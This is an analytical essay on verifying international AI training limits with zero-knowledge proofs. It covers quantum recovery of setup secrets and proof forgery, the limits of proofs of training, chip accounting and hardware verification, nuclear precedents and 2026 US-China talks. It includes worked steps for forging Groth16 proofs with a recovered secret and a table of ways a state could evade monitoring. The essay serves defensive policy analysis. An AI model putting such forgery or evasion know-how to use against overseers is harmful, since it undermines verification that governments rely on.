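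Sometimes the existence of a proof is itself valuable information. Campanelli and colleagues give the example of a company that offers a reward for bugs in its software. Once someone proves they have found a bug, the company can delay the product's release without paying for the details. Similarly, a state that proved its model had passed a very difficult test would reveal to its rival that such a model was possible.

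## Could a quantum computer recover the secret after the ceremony?

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the setup secret from the public parameters, even if every contributor had been honest and deleted their share. No known machine is close to large enough, but estimates of the necessary size have fallen quickly, and an agreement between states might have to last for decades. Choosing a transparent proof system does not by itself remove the danger, because many of these systems depend on the same mathematical problem being hard to solve.

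### One calculation instead of every contributor's secret

Only one number below the modulus gives the point [tau], so the published parameters determine tau. Tau stays secret only because ordinary computers find it hard to recover a number from a curve point, a task called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve this problem quickly.

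Suppose an attacker wants to find the 35 behind the point [35] in the small example. Adding m copies of [1] and n copies of [35] gives the point [m + 35n]. Raising m by 35 and lowering n by 1 gives the same point, so the points repeat in a pattern that depends on the secret. An ordinary computer would have to try pairs of numbers until two gave the same point. A quantum computer can do the addition on a superposition, a state that combines all the pairs. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the pattern measurable, and the attacker can work out the 35 from the measurement.

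The attacker does not need the contributors' own secrets, the 7 and the 5, so parameters from a hundred honest contributors would take no more work to break than parameters from two.

Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack. The attacker uses the quantum computer once and can then forge proofs on ordinary computers for as long as the parameters stay in use. One of their examples is Tornado Cash, a private payment service. An attacker could withdraw more money than they had deposited, and nobody would notice until the shared pool was empty.

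With Groth16, the attacker could recover delta instead of tau. In the earlier example, where delta was 6, the forger needed a point hiding −30 divided by 6 and could not compute it. An attacker who had recovered delta could work out that the hidden number is −5, or 96 modulo 101. The right side of the verifier's equation then becomes 36 + 30 + 96 × 6 = 642, which leaves the required remainder of 36 when divided by 101.

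Recovering tau would be more useful to an attacker than recovering delta, because every circuit built on the same Phase 1 shares tau. Each Phase 2 publishes points that hide a known polynomial's value at tau, divided by delta. An attacker who knows tau can calculate that value and divide it out to get the point [1/delta], which is enough to forge proofs for the circuit. Repeating Phase 2 would therefore not stop the attacker.

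### How large would the machine have to be?

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues estimated that breaking a 256-bit curve would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations, they expect both versions to need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, with the first taking 23 minutes and the second 18. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes this as roughly a 20-fold reduction in physical qubits. Google corrected the zero-knowledge proof behind these figures after Trail of Bits forged one, but open circuits that other researchers published later support the figures.

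Because the parameters do not change, an attacker could spend months recovering tau, and could therefore use a smaller or slower machine than a thief who has only about ten minutes to intercept a Bitcoin payment. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, the start-up Oratomic has designed a machine that would use 10,000 neutral atoms as qubits and take three years. A version with 26,000 would take ten days. Other researchers had not yet reviewed these figures, and a physicist outside the company said that the faster design relied on more speculative assumptions.

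Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that the calculation would take about 30,000 qubits and one hour on the kind of hardware that their company, Alice & Bob, is developing. They call this a rough upper bound, but they assume that no bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of qubit error, occur during the calculation. Even their much shorter test problem would require qubits that resist bit-flips for about two months, far longer than anyone has measured.

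| Design | Physical qubits | Time to recover one 256-bit secret |
|---|---|---|
| Google, superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Alice & Bob, cat qubits | About 30,000 | 1 hour |
| Oratomic, faster version | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Oratomic, smaller version | 10,000 | 3 years |

An attacker with time to spare could also split the calculation. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replace one long run with 102 shorter ones, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The total work, measured as qubits multiplied by gates, is about 26 times that of one long run, but the machine has to keep its quantum state intact for only one short run at a time. At the speed Google assumes, each run would take about three minutes and the whole attack about five hours.

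Real machines are far behind these designs. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, according to Physics World, and the largest array of neutral atoms has 6,100 but has not yet performed calculations. Marin Ivezic, replying to an April 2026 question on a cryptography forum (Simon 2026, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*), wrote that the deepest logical calculation anyone had demonstrated was about 10,000 operations long. Google's shorter version needs 70 million Toffoli gates. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) cites a June statement by a Coinbase advisory board that no quantum computer can break blockchain cryptography today.

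Forecasts vary widely. Long and colleagues cite one that puts the first break of a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033, under stated assumptions about hardware. Babbush and colleagues warn against waiting for a small demonstration, such as a break of a 32-bit curve, because they expect progress to come in jumps. A break of a 256-bit curve might follow soon afterwards.

### The curves that ceremonies use

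All these estimates are for 256-bit curves without a practical pairing, mostly secp256k1, which Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. KZG and Groth16 need curves with a practical pairing, so the figures don't apply to them exactly. Babbush and colleagues have made no rigorous estimates for pairing curves, but they expect BN254 to be only moderately harder to break and BLS12-381 to need a somewhat larger machine.

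The prime behind secp256k1 is very close to a power of two, which simplifies the arithmetic. Schrottenloher's circuit for an arbitrary 256-bit prime uses the same number of qubits as his secp256k1 circuit and about 1.5 times as many Toffoli gates, so BN254 might be harder to attack by a similar factor. Scaling his low-qubit circuit up to the 381-bit coordinates of BLS12-381 gives roughly 1,750 logical qubits and 235 million Toffoli gates, which would take about an hour at Google's speed. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows that changing the curve would not add much protection.

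A much larger curve would not protect the secret for long either. Babbush and colleagues calculate that attacking a 1,024-bit curve would require almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times the running time. An 18-minute attack would then take about 19 hours, which is still practical against parameters that stay in use for years.

### A machine that nobody knows about

If A secretly built such a machine, it could forge proofs of compliance without stealing B's secret or having taken part in the ceremony. Having each state make the parameters for the proofs it receives would be no safer, because A could calculate B's secret from the parameters B gave it. A could also pass the secret to an ally, since it is only a 32-byte number.

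Babbush and colleagues expect research to become less open as machines approach this size, and they suggest that the first sign of such a machine might be an attack on a blockchain. Coin thefts would be visible, but a state that used its machine only to forge proofs of training would leave no such sign, because the forged proofs would look like honest ones. Even if A had no such machine, B could accuse it of having one, and A would have no good way to prove otherwise.

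### Which proofs would still count?

A proof that B accepted before anyone could calculate the secret remains good evidence. Suppose A sent B a proof in 2027, and the first quantum computer able to calculate the secret started running in 2031. Nobody could have used that computer to forge the 2027 proof, so B has no new reason to doubt it. A proof that A made in 2032 with the same parameters would be worthless as evidence.

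B would have to be sure when each proof was made. In 2032 A could forge a proof and claim that it was five years old. B could check its own records, but other countries would need independent evidence, such as a hash of the proof that A had published widely in 2027. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature on the date would not be enough, because A's quantum computer could forge that too. If A had kept the computer secret, nobody else would know when A became able to forge proofs, and B would have to doubt every proof made since the earliest date that was plausible.

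Old commitments would also become unreliable for new proofs. If A had committed to its weights in 2027 with KZG, it could open that commitment to false values in 2032. A 2027 hash of the weights mixed with a random number would still tie A to the original weights.

The prover's privacy would be much safer. No amount of computing power can extract the private data from a stored Groth16 proof if the proof was made honestly, because the random numbers in it hide the data. By contrast, a spy can store encrypted messages and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available.

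New parameters on the same curve would not restore soundness, because the attacker would run the machine again to recover the new [tau]. About half of Shor's calculation depends only on the curve, and Babbush and colleagues point out that an attacker can do that half in advance, which would cut the time to recover a new secret on Google's design to about nine minutes. A new ceremony every year would help against a machine that took three years for each secret, but only if the states knew that their rival had nothing faster.

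### No ceremony, but the same weakness

Pedersen commitments have no setup secret, but a quantum computer could work out how their public points are related. A prover who knew that relation could change a list after committing to it, as in the earlier example. Babbush and colleagues count this as an on-setup attack too, because the prover can reuse the relation on ordinary computers.

Bulletproofs, a transparent proof system that the cryptocurrency Monero uses, is vulnerable for the same reason. The Pasta curves that Halo 2 uses would not help, since Babbush and colleagues expect them to be about as hard to break as secp256k1.

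Hash-based systems avoid elliptic curves. To commit to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, the prover hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To open the third number, it reveals the 2, the hash of the 7 and the combined hash of the first pair. The verifier recalculates the final hash and checks that it matches the published one. In practice the prover mixes a random number into each entry so that nobody can guess the values.

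To cheat, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, and Shor's algorithm does not help with that. Another quantum method, Grover's algorithm, speeds up brute-force searches, but the speedup is much smaller. Babbush and colleagues illustrate this with Bitcoin mining, which is also a search through hashes. Even if a quantum computer could calculate the hash function SHA-256 in a microsecond, which they call a fantastical assumption, it would be about 440 times slower than a common mining machine.

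### What would the replacements cost?

Hash-based proofs are long because every opening includes a chain of hashes. For a list of about a billion numbers, the chain has 30 hashes and takes up 960 bytes. The prover must also show that the numbers are the values of a polynomial of limited degree. Commonly, the prover folds the list into a new one half as long, commits to that, and repeats until the list is very short, while the verifier checks random positions at every stage.

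One check through all 30 lists needs 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 hashes, or about 15 kilobytes. If each check had an even chance of catching a cheat, 100 checks would reduce the cheat's chance of success to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Those 100 checks would take up about 1.5 megabytes, and an ordinary computer could verify them in a fraction of a second. The table compares this with other families, using similar rough estimates for a billion numbers. A complete proof may need several such commitments, but designers can also shorten the chains.

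| Method | Setup secret? | Would Shor's algorithm break it? | Data sent | Work to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 on BLS12-381 | Yes | Yes | 192 bytes | A few pairings |
| KZG commitment and opening | Yes | Yes | 96 bytes | Two pairings |
| Pedersen in the Hyrax layout | No | Yes | About 2.6 MB | About 65,000 curve multiplications |
| Bulletproofs | No | Yes | About 2 kB | About a billion curve multiplications |
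| Hash-based | No | No | About 1.5 MB | About 46,500 hashes |

Replacing Groth16 or KZG with hash-based methods would make proofs thousands of times longer, but two governments could still send and check them easily. Replacing Pedersen commitments with hashes might not increase size at all. Hash-based proofs are longer than Bulletproofs but much faster to check.

A Groth16 wrapper would bring back the setup secret, so the states would need a hash-based system that is zero-knowledge by itself.

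Lattice-based systems are another possible replacement. They rely on the difficulty of finding small whole-number solutions to large sets of equations modulo some number. Babbush and colleagues recommend both hash-based and lattice-based protocols as long-term remedies, but their example of a working protocol, the Ethereum payment network Starknet, uses hashes.

Some lattice schemes use a setup secret to shorten their proofs, but they are not a practical choice for two rival states today. Powers of Tau works because contributors can multiply hidden numbers as often as they like. In a lattice scheme the numbers have to stay small, and repeated multiplication makes them grow, so the states would need a different ceremony protocol, one without a comparable public track record. They would also have to trust again that a secret had been destroyed, in return for shorter proofs that they do not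 need.

Nobody has proved that hashes or lattices will withstand every quantum attack. Pappalardo and colleagues note that people trust methods based on them because no efficient attacks are known, and they want researchers to put as much effort into attacking these methods as they have put into Shor's algorithm.

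## What would a sound proof leave unverified in an AI agreement?

A sound proof shows that an agreed computation leads from one set of committed numbers to another. It cannot show that a state ran no other computation, which is the hardest thing to check in an agreement that limits AI training.

Suppose states A and B ban any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and A declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵. A commits to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights. It then proves that running the agreed training program on the data and starting weights produces the final weights in that number of operations. Even if the parameters, the program and the cryptography have no faults, A could still break the agreement in several ways.

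### What the proof takes as given

Training normally starts from random weights. The commitment hides the starting weights, so B can't tell whether they are random or come from a model that A had already trained in secret. If the secret training took another 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, and the proof would cover only half of them. The states can prevent this by using an agreed formula to calculate the starting weights from a public random number.

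The origin of the data is harder to verify. A could use a forbidden model to write the texts that the declared model learns from, which would pass on some of the forbidden model's abilities. The texts would still match the commitment, and the proof would still be valid.

A could also offer a proof that takes much less computation, showing that the chip use in its logs adds up to less than the limit. B would then have to trust that the logs were genuine, because A could commit to invented ones.

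A also chooses which runs to declare. It could prove a small run and carry out a forbidden one in the same building, or in a data centre B doesn't know about. No calculation on committed numbers can rule this out, because it can't detect whether other chips were running.

Finally, A might deploy a different model from the one it committed to. B could ask for a proof of inference with every output, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that such proofs would cost far too much for the largest models. None of the four vendors it examined sells them.

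Proving only a sample of the outputs would take less computation. A could publish a hash of each output combined with its input and a random number, and B could then choose 500 outputs at random for A to prove. If 1% of the outputs came from another model, the sample would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. Even if each proof took 10,000 times as much computation as producing the output, all 500 proofs would take as much as producing five million outputs. But B can sample only outputs whose hashes A has published, and A would not publish hashes for a model it used in secret.

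### A cheat needs only one way round

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the declared training or use of a model happen as declared?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did the known data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Does the state have large numbers of AI chips that the verifier doesn't know about?

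A proof of training can show with near certainty that a declared run happened as declared. It can also show that the run complied with any rule a program can check, such as a limit on operations. It shows nothing about undeclared work or hidden chips.

A state that cheats will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting the best-hidden kind. Suppose state B would catch a false declaration by state A 95% of the time but would find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A nearly perfect proof would raise the 95%, but A could still train in a hidden data centre and escape detection 70% of the time.

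Someone also has to decide whether the limit is right. As developers find more efficient training methods, they can build the same model with fewer operations, so runs below a fixed limit may become more dangerous every year.

### Accounting for the chips

Most published plans deal with undeclared training by tracking AI chips. Large-scale training needs thousands of them, whereas a model and its training program fit on a few disks that are easy to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too little chip time remains for a violation.

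Suppose A's data centre has 40,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need about 2.9 million days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

| | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available in 100 days | 4.0 million |
| Needed for the declared run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.7 million |
| Left over | 2.3 million |
| Needed to exceed the limit | 2.9 million |

The data centre alone could not have carried out a forbidden run in the time left over, but two such data centres would together have 4.6 million spare chip-days, which would be enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

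A could also claim that its software was slow and that the declared run took all 4 million chip-days. The proof establishes how many operations the run needed but not how long the chips took. B would need its own measurements, for example from power meters. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow and for chips that use more power than the work requires. But power readings are imprecise, and a 10% error here would be 400,000 chip-days.

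All this assumes that B knows where the chips are. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. But each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake its reports.

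An alternative is to make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text a finished model produces, but not the huge amounts of data chips exchange when they train a large model together. This would probably require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

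An earlier survey, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, lists ten methods for finding unauthorised training runs and data centres. A state can use five of them without its rival's permission:

| Method | How a rival might evade it |
|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
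| Customs records | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Keep the organisation small and secretive |

Three more methods require access, namely inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on specially designed chips that would report their location or any unauthorised use. Wasil and colleagues compare the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. To evade all the methods in the table, a state would need an underground data centre with disguised power and cooling, chips that no customs office had recorded, untraceable money and loyal staff.

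### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues organise similar methods into six layers. Any one layer, if fully developed, could be enough to answer all four of their questions, so the whole system would not fail if one layer did.

| Layer | What the verifier would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Experts can probably break today's versions |
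| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, combined with re-running work | Power readings and repeated parts of declared runs | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A violation might involve few people, all of them loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | Staff might lie convincingly |
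| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries would find the evidence hard to check |

The main alternative to a proof of training would be re-execution. A would save the state of its model at regular intervals, and B would repeat the training for randomly chosen intervals to see whether it got approximately the same results. B would need A's data and weights, so this would have to happen in a "trusted cluster". B would supply and operate the computers, while A would control the building and everything that left it. A might allow out only a "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order".

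The layers that rely on people would be quicker to set up. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, B would have a 94% chance of finding out. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26%. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, which would weaken this kind of evidence.

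Staff could also help check the commitments behind a proof. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's declarations. An engineer who had worked on a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would know that a declaration of 6 × 10²⁵ was incomplete, even though the proof was valid.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to begin very soon, but say that most of their mechanisms need years of research. Until then, intrusive inspections can replace much of the missing technology if governments are willing to accept them. They estimate that one less revealing technology, a secure processor that would sit next to an existing AI chip and check its work, could be ready for use in under two years.

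### What role do these plans give to zero-knowledge proofs?

The three plans give zero-knowledge proofs almost no role. None of Baker and colleagues' six layers relies on them. In their main text, they propose protecting secrets with trusted clusters and Confidential Computing. Confidential Computing is a chip feature that is supposed to run an approved program on data that neither side can see. They mention zk-SNARKs in an appendix on related work.

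In their executive summary, Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" to describe both secure hardware that checks a chip's work without leaking it and a mutually trusted AI system that could inspect a model and report only its verdict. Neither is a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic sense. Wasil and colleagues call for research into hardware that protects privacy, but none of their ten methods is a zero-knowledge proof either.

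These plans do not use public parameters, so nobody has to decide who generates them. But secure hardware raises a similar problem. A chip that signs records of its work needs a secret key, and anyone who copies the key can forge the records. The chip must also accept only approved system software. The company that sells the chip usually decides what to approve, so China might have to trust Nvidia, and the United States might have to trust Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could decide instead.

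A chip's key, like the keys in Simmons's monitoring stations, has to stay secret for years in a building that belongs to the state with the most to gain from extracting it.

### Hardware, re-execution or cryptography?

The main reason to prefer hardware or re-execution is that proofs require far more computation. Repeating a random 1% of a training run takes about 1% of the original computation. If proving the whole run took 10,000 times the original computation, it would take about a million times as much as the re-execution.

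Hardware can also reveal work that a state did not declare, which a proof of a declared run cannot show. For example, a chip can record everything it does, or a meter can measure all the power entering a building. Human inspectors can also follow up an odd result with a new test, whereas a proof covers only what the states wrote the program to check beforehand.

The UK's AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential information.

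The first argument for cryptography is that such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues also cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

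A proof's soundness does not depend on the prover's hardware. State A can generate the proof on chips that have back doors, and State B can check it on a computer that B trusts. If the states find a mistake in the program, they can correct it without replacing any chips. State A's data and weights can also stay in its own buildings, whereas re-execution requires A to copy parts of them into a trusted cluster.

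A complete proof is also stricter than re-execution. A verifier who reruns only a sample of the training can miss a single replaced iteration and has to accept small differences between machines' results. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat might invent results that pass such a check without doing the declared training, and that preventing this requires further tests. A sound proof of every iteration would prevent this kind of fraud.

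These advantages will matter little for the largest models until proofs require far less computation. In the meantime, states could use proofs for smaller jobs where hardware evidence already exists but is too sensitive to share. Suppose A has 100 data centres, each with a meter that signs a daily figure for the chip time not yet accounted for. After 100 days, A could prove that the 10,000 signed figures added up to less than 2.9 million chip-days without revealing how busy any one data centre was. This would take vastly less computation than proving a training run. It would also remove the danger of invented logs, provided B could trust the meters and knew they covered every chip.

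Proofs could also support rules about training data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how auditors could use ZKAudit to check for copyrighted material or censorship without seeing the data.

Hardware and proofs can therefore be used together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats them as complementary parts of an international system of oversight, and *Beyond Training* cites research that combines them to reduce the overhead of verification. For a compute limit, however, hardware or inspectors would matter more than the proof. B could re-run a sample if it had no proof, but it could not tell what A had left out of its declarations without hardware or inspectors.

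### What nuclear inspectors missed

A proof of training would not reveal training runs that a state never declared, and nuclear inspections once had a similar gap. States that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons declared their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked those declarations with measurements and cameras. According to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

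More precise measurements at the declared facilities would not have solved this problem. Under agreements introduced after Iraq, the agency can much more easily visit undeclared sites, often after a tip from another country's intelligence service. Better cryptography would likewise not help B find a hidden data centre, but a right to inspect suspicious buildings might.

States accepted these incomplete systems for years. Some early US-Soviet treaties relied only on satellites and, presumably, spies. Nonproliferation inspections gradually expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of treaty: nonproliferation treaties, limits on US and Soviet arsenals, and test bans.

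This record is encouraging but short. It includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and undiscovered violations would not appear in it. Baker also wrote that governments would probably accept less costly and intrusive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they saw AI as a less urgent threat.

He recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly once they have the political will. Two states could begin with declared runs, checked by re-execution or, for small models, by proofs. The agreement should also specify from the start how inspectors could investigate undeclared runs. Otherwise the states might wait for a failure like the one in Iraq before giving inspectors that power.

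### Is there a rule to verify yet?

The United States and China have not announced any AI rule that a proof of training could help enforce. After a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing calls it AI. Both statements describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on training.

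On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff their planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need its own system for companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

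Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A proof of training could not verify such a promise. Cryptography might show that an officer's key was used to approve a strike, but not that a person had considered the decision.

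Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. He admitted that the two had not defined those safeguards, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

Testing is the most promising subject for a future proof. Bessent said earlier in November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If they ever agreed on a test and a maximum score, each could prove its models' results without handing over the weights. Low scores would still be easy to fake, however.

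The political conditions for a limit on training look poor. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the two countries can agree on for now.

The United States is restricting China's chip supply on its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rented chips would also be a problem for an agreement on training, because a state could keep every data centre on its own territory within the limit and carry out the forbidden run abroad, unless the host countries also took part in the chip accounting.
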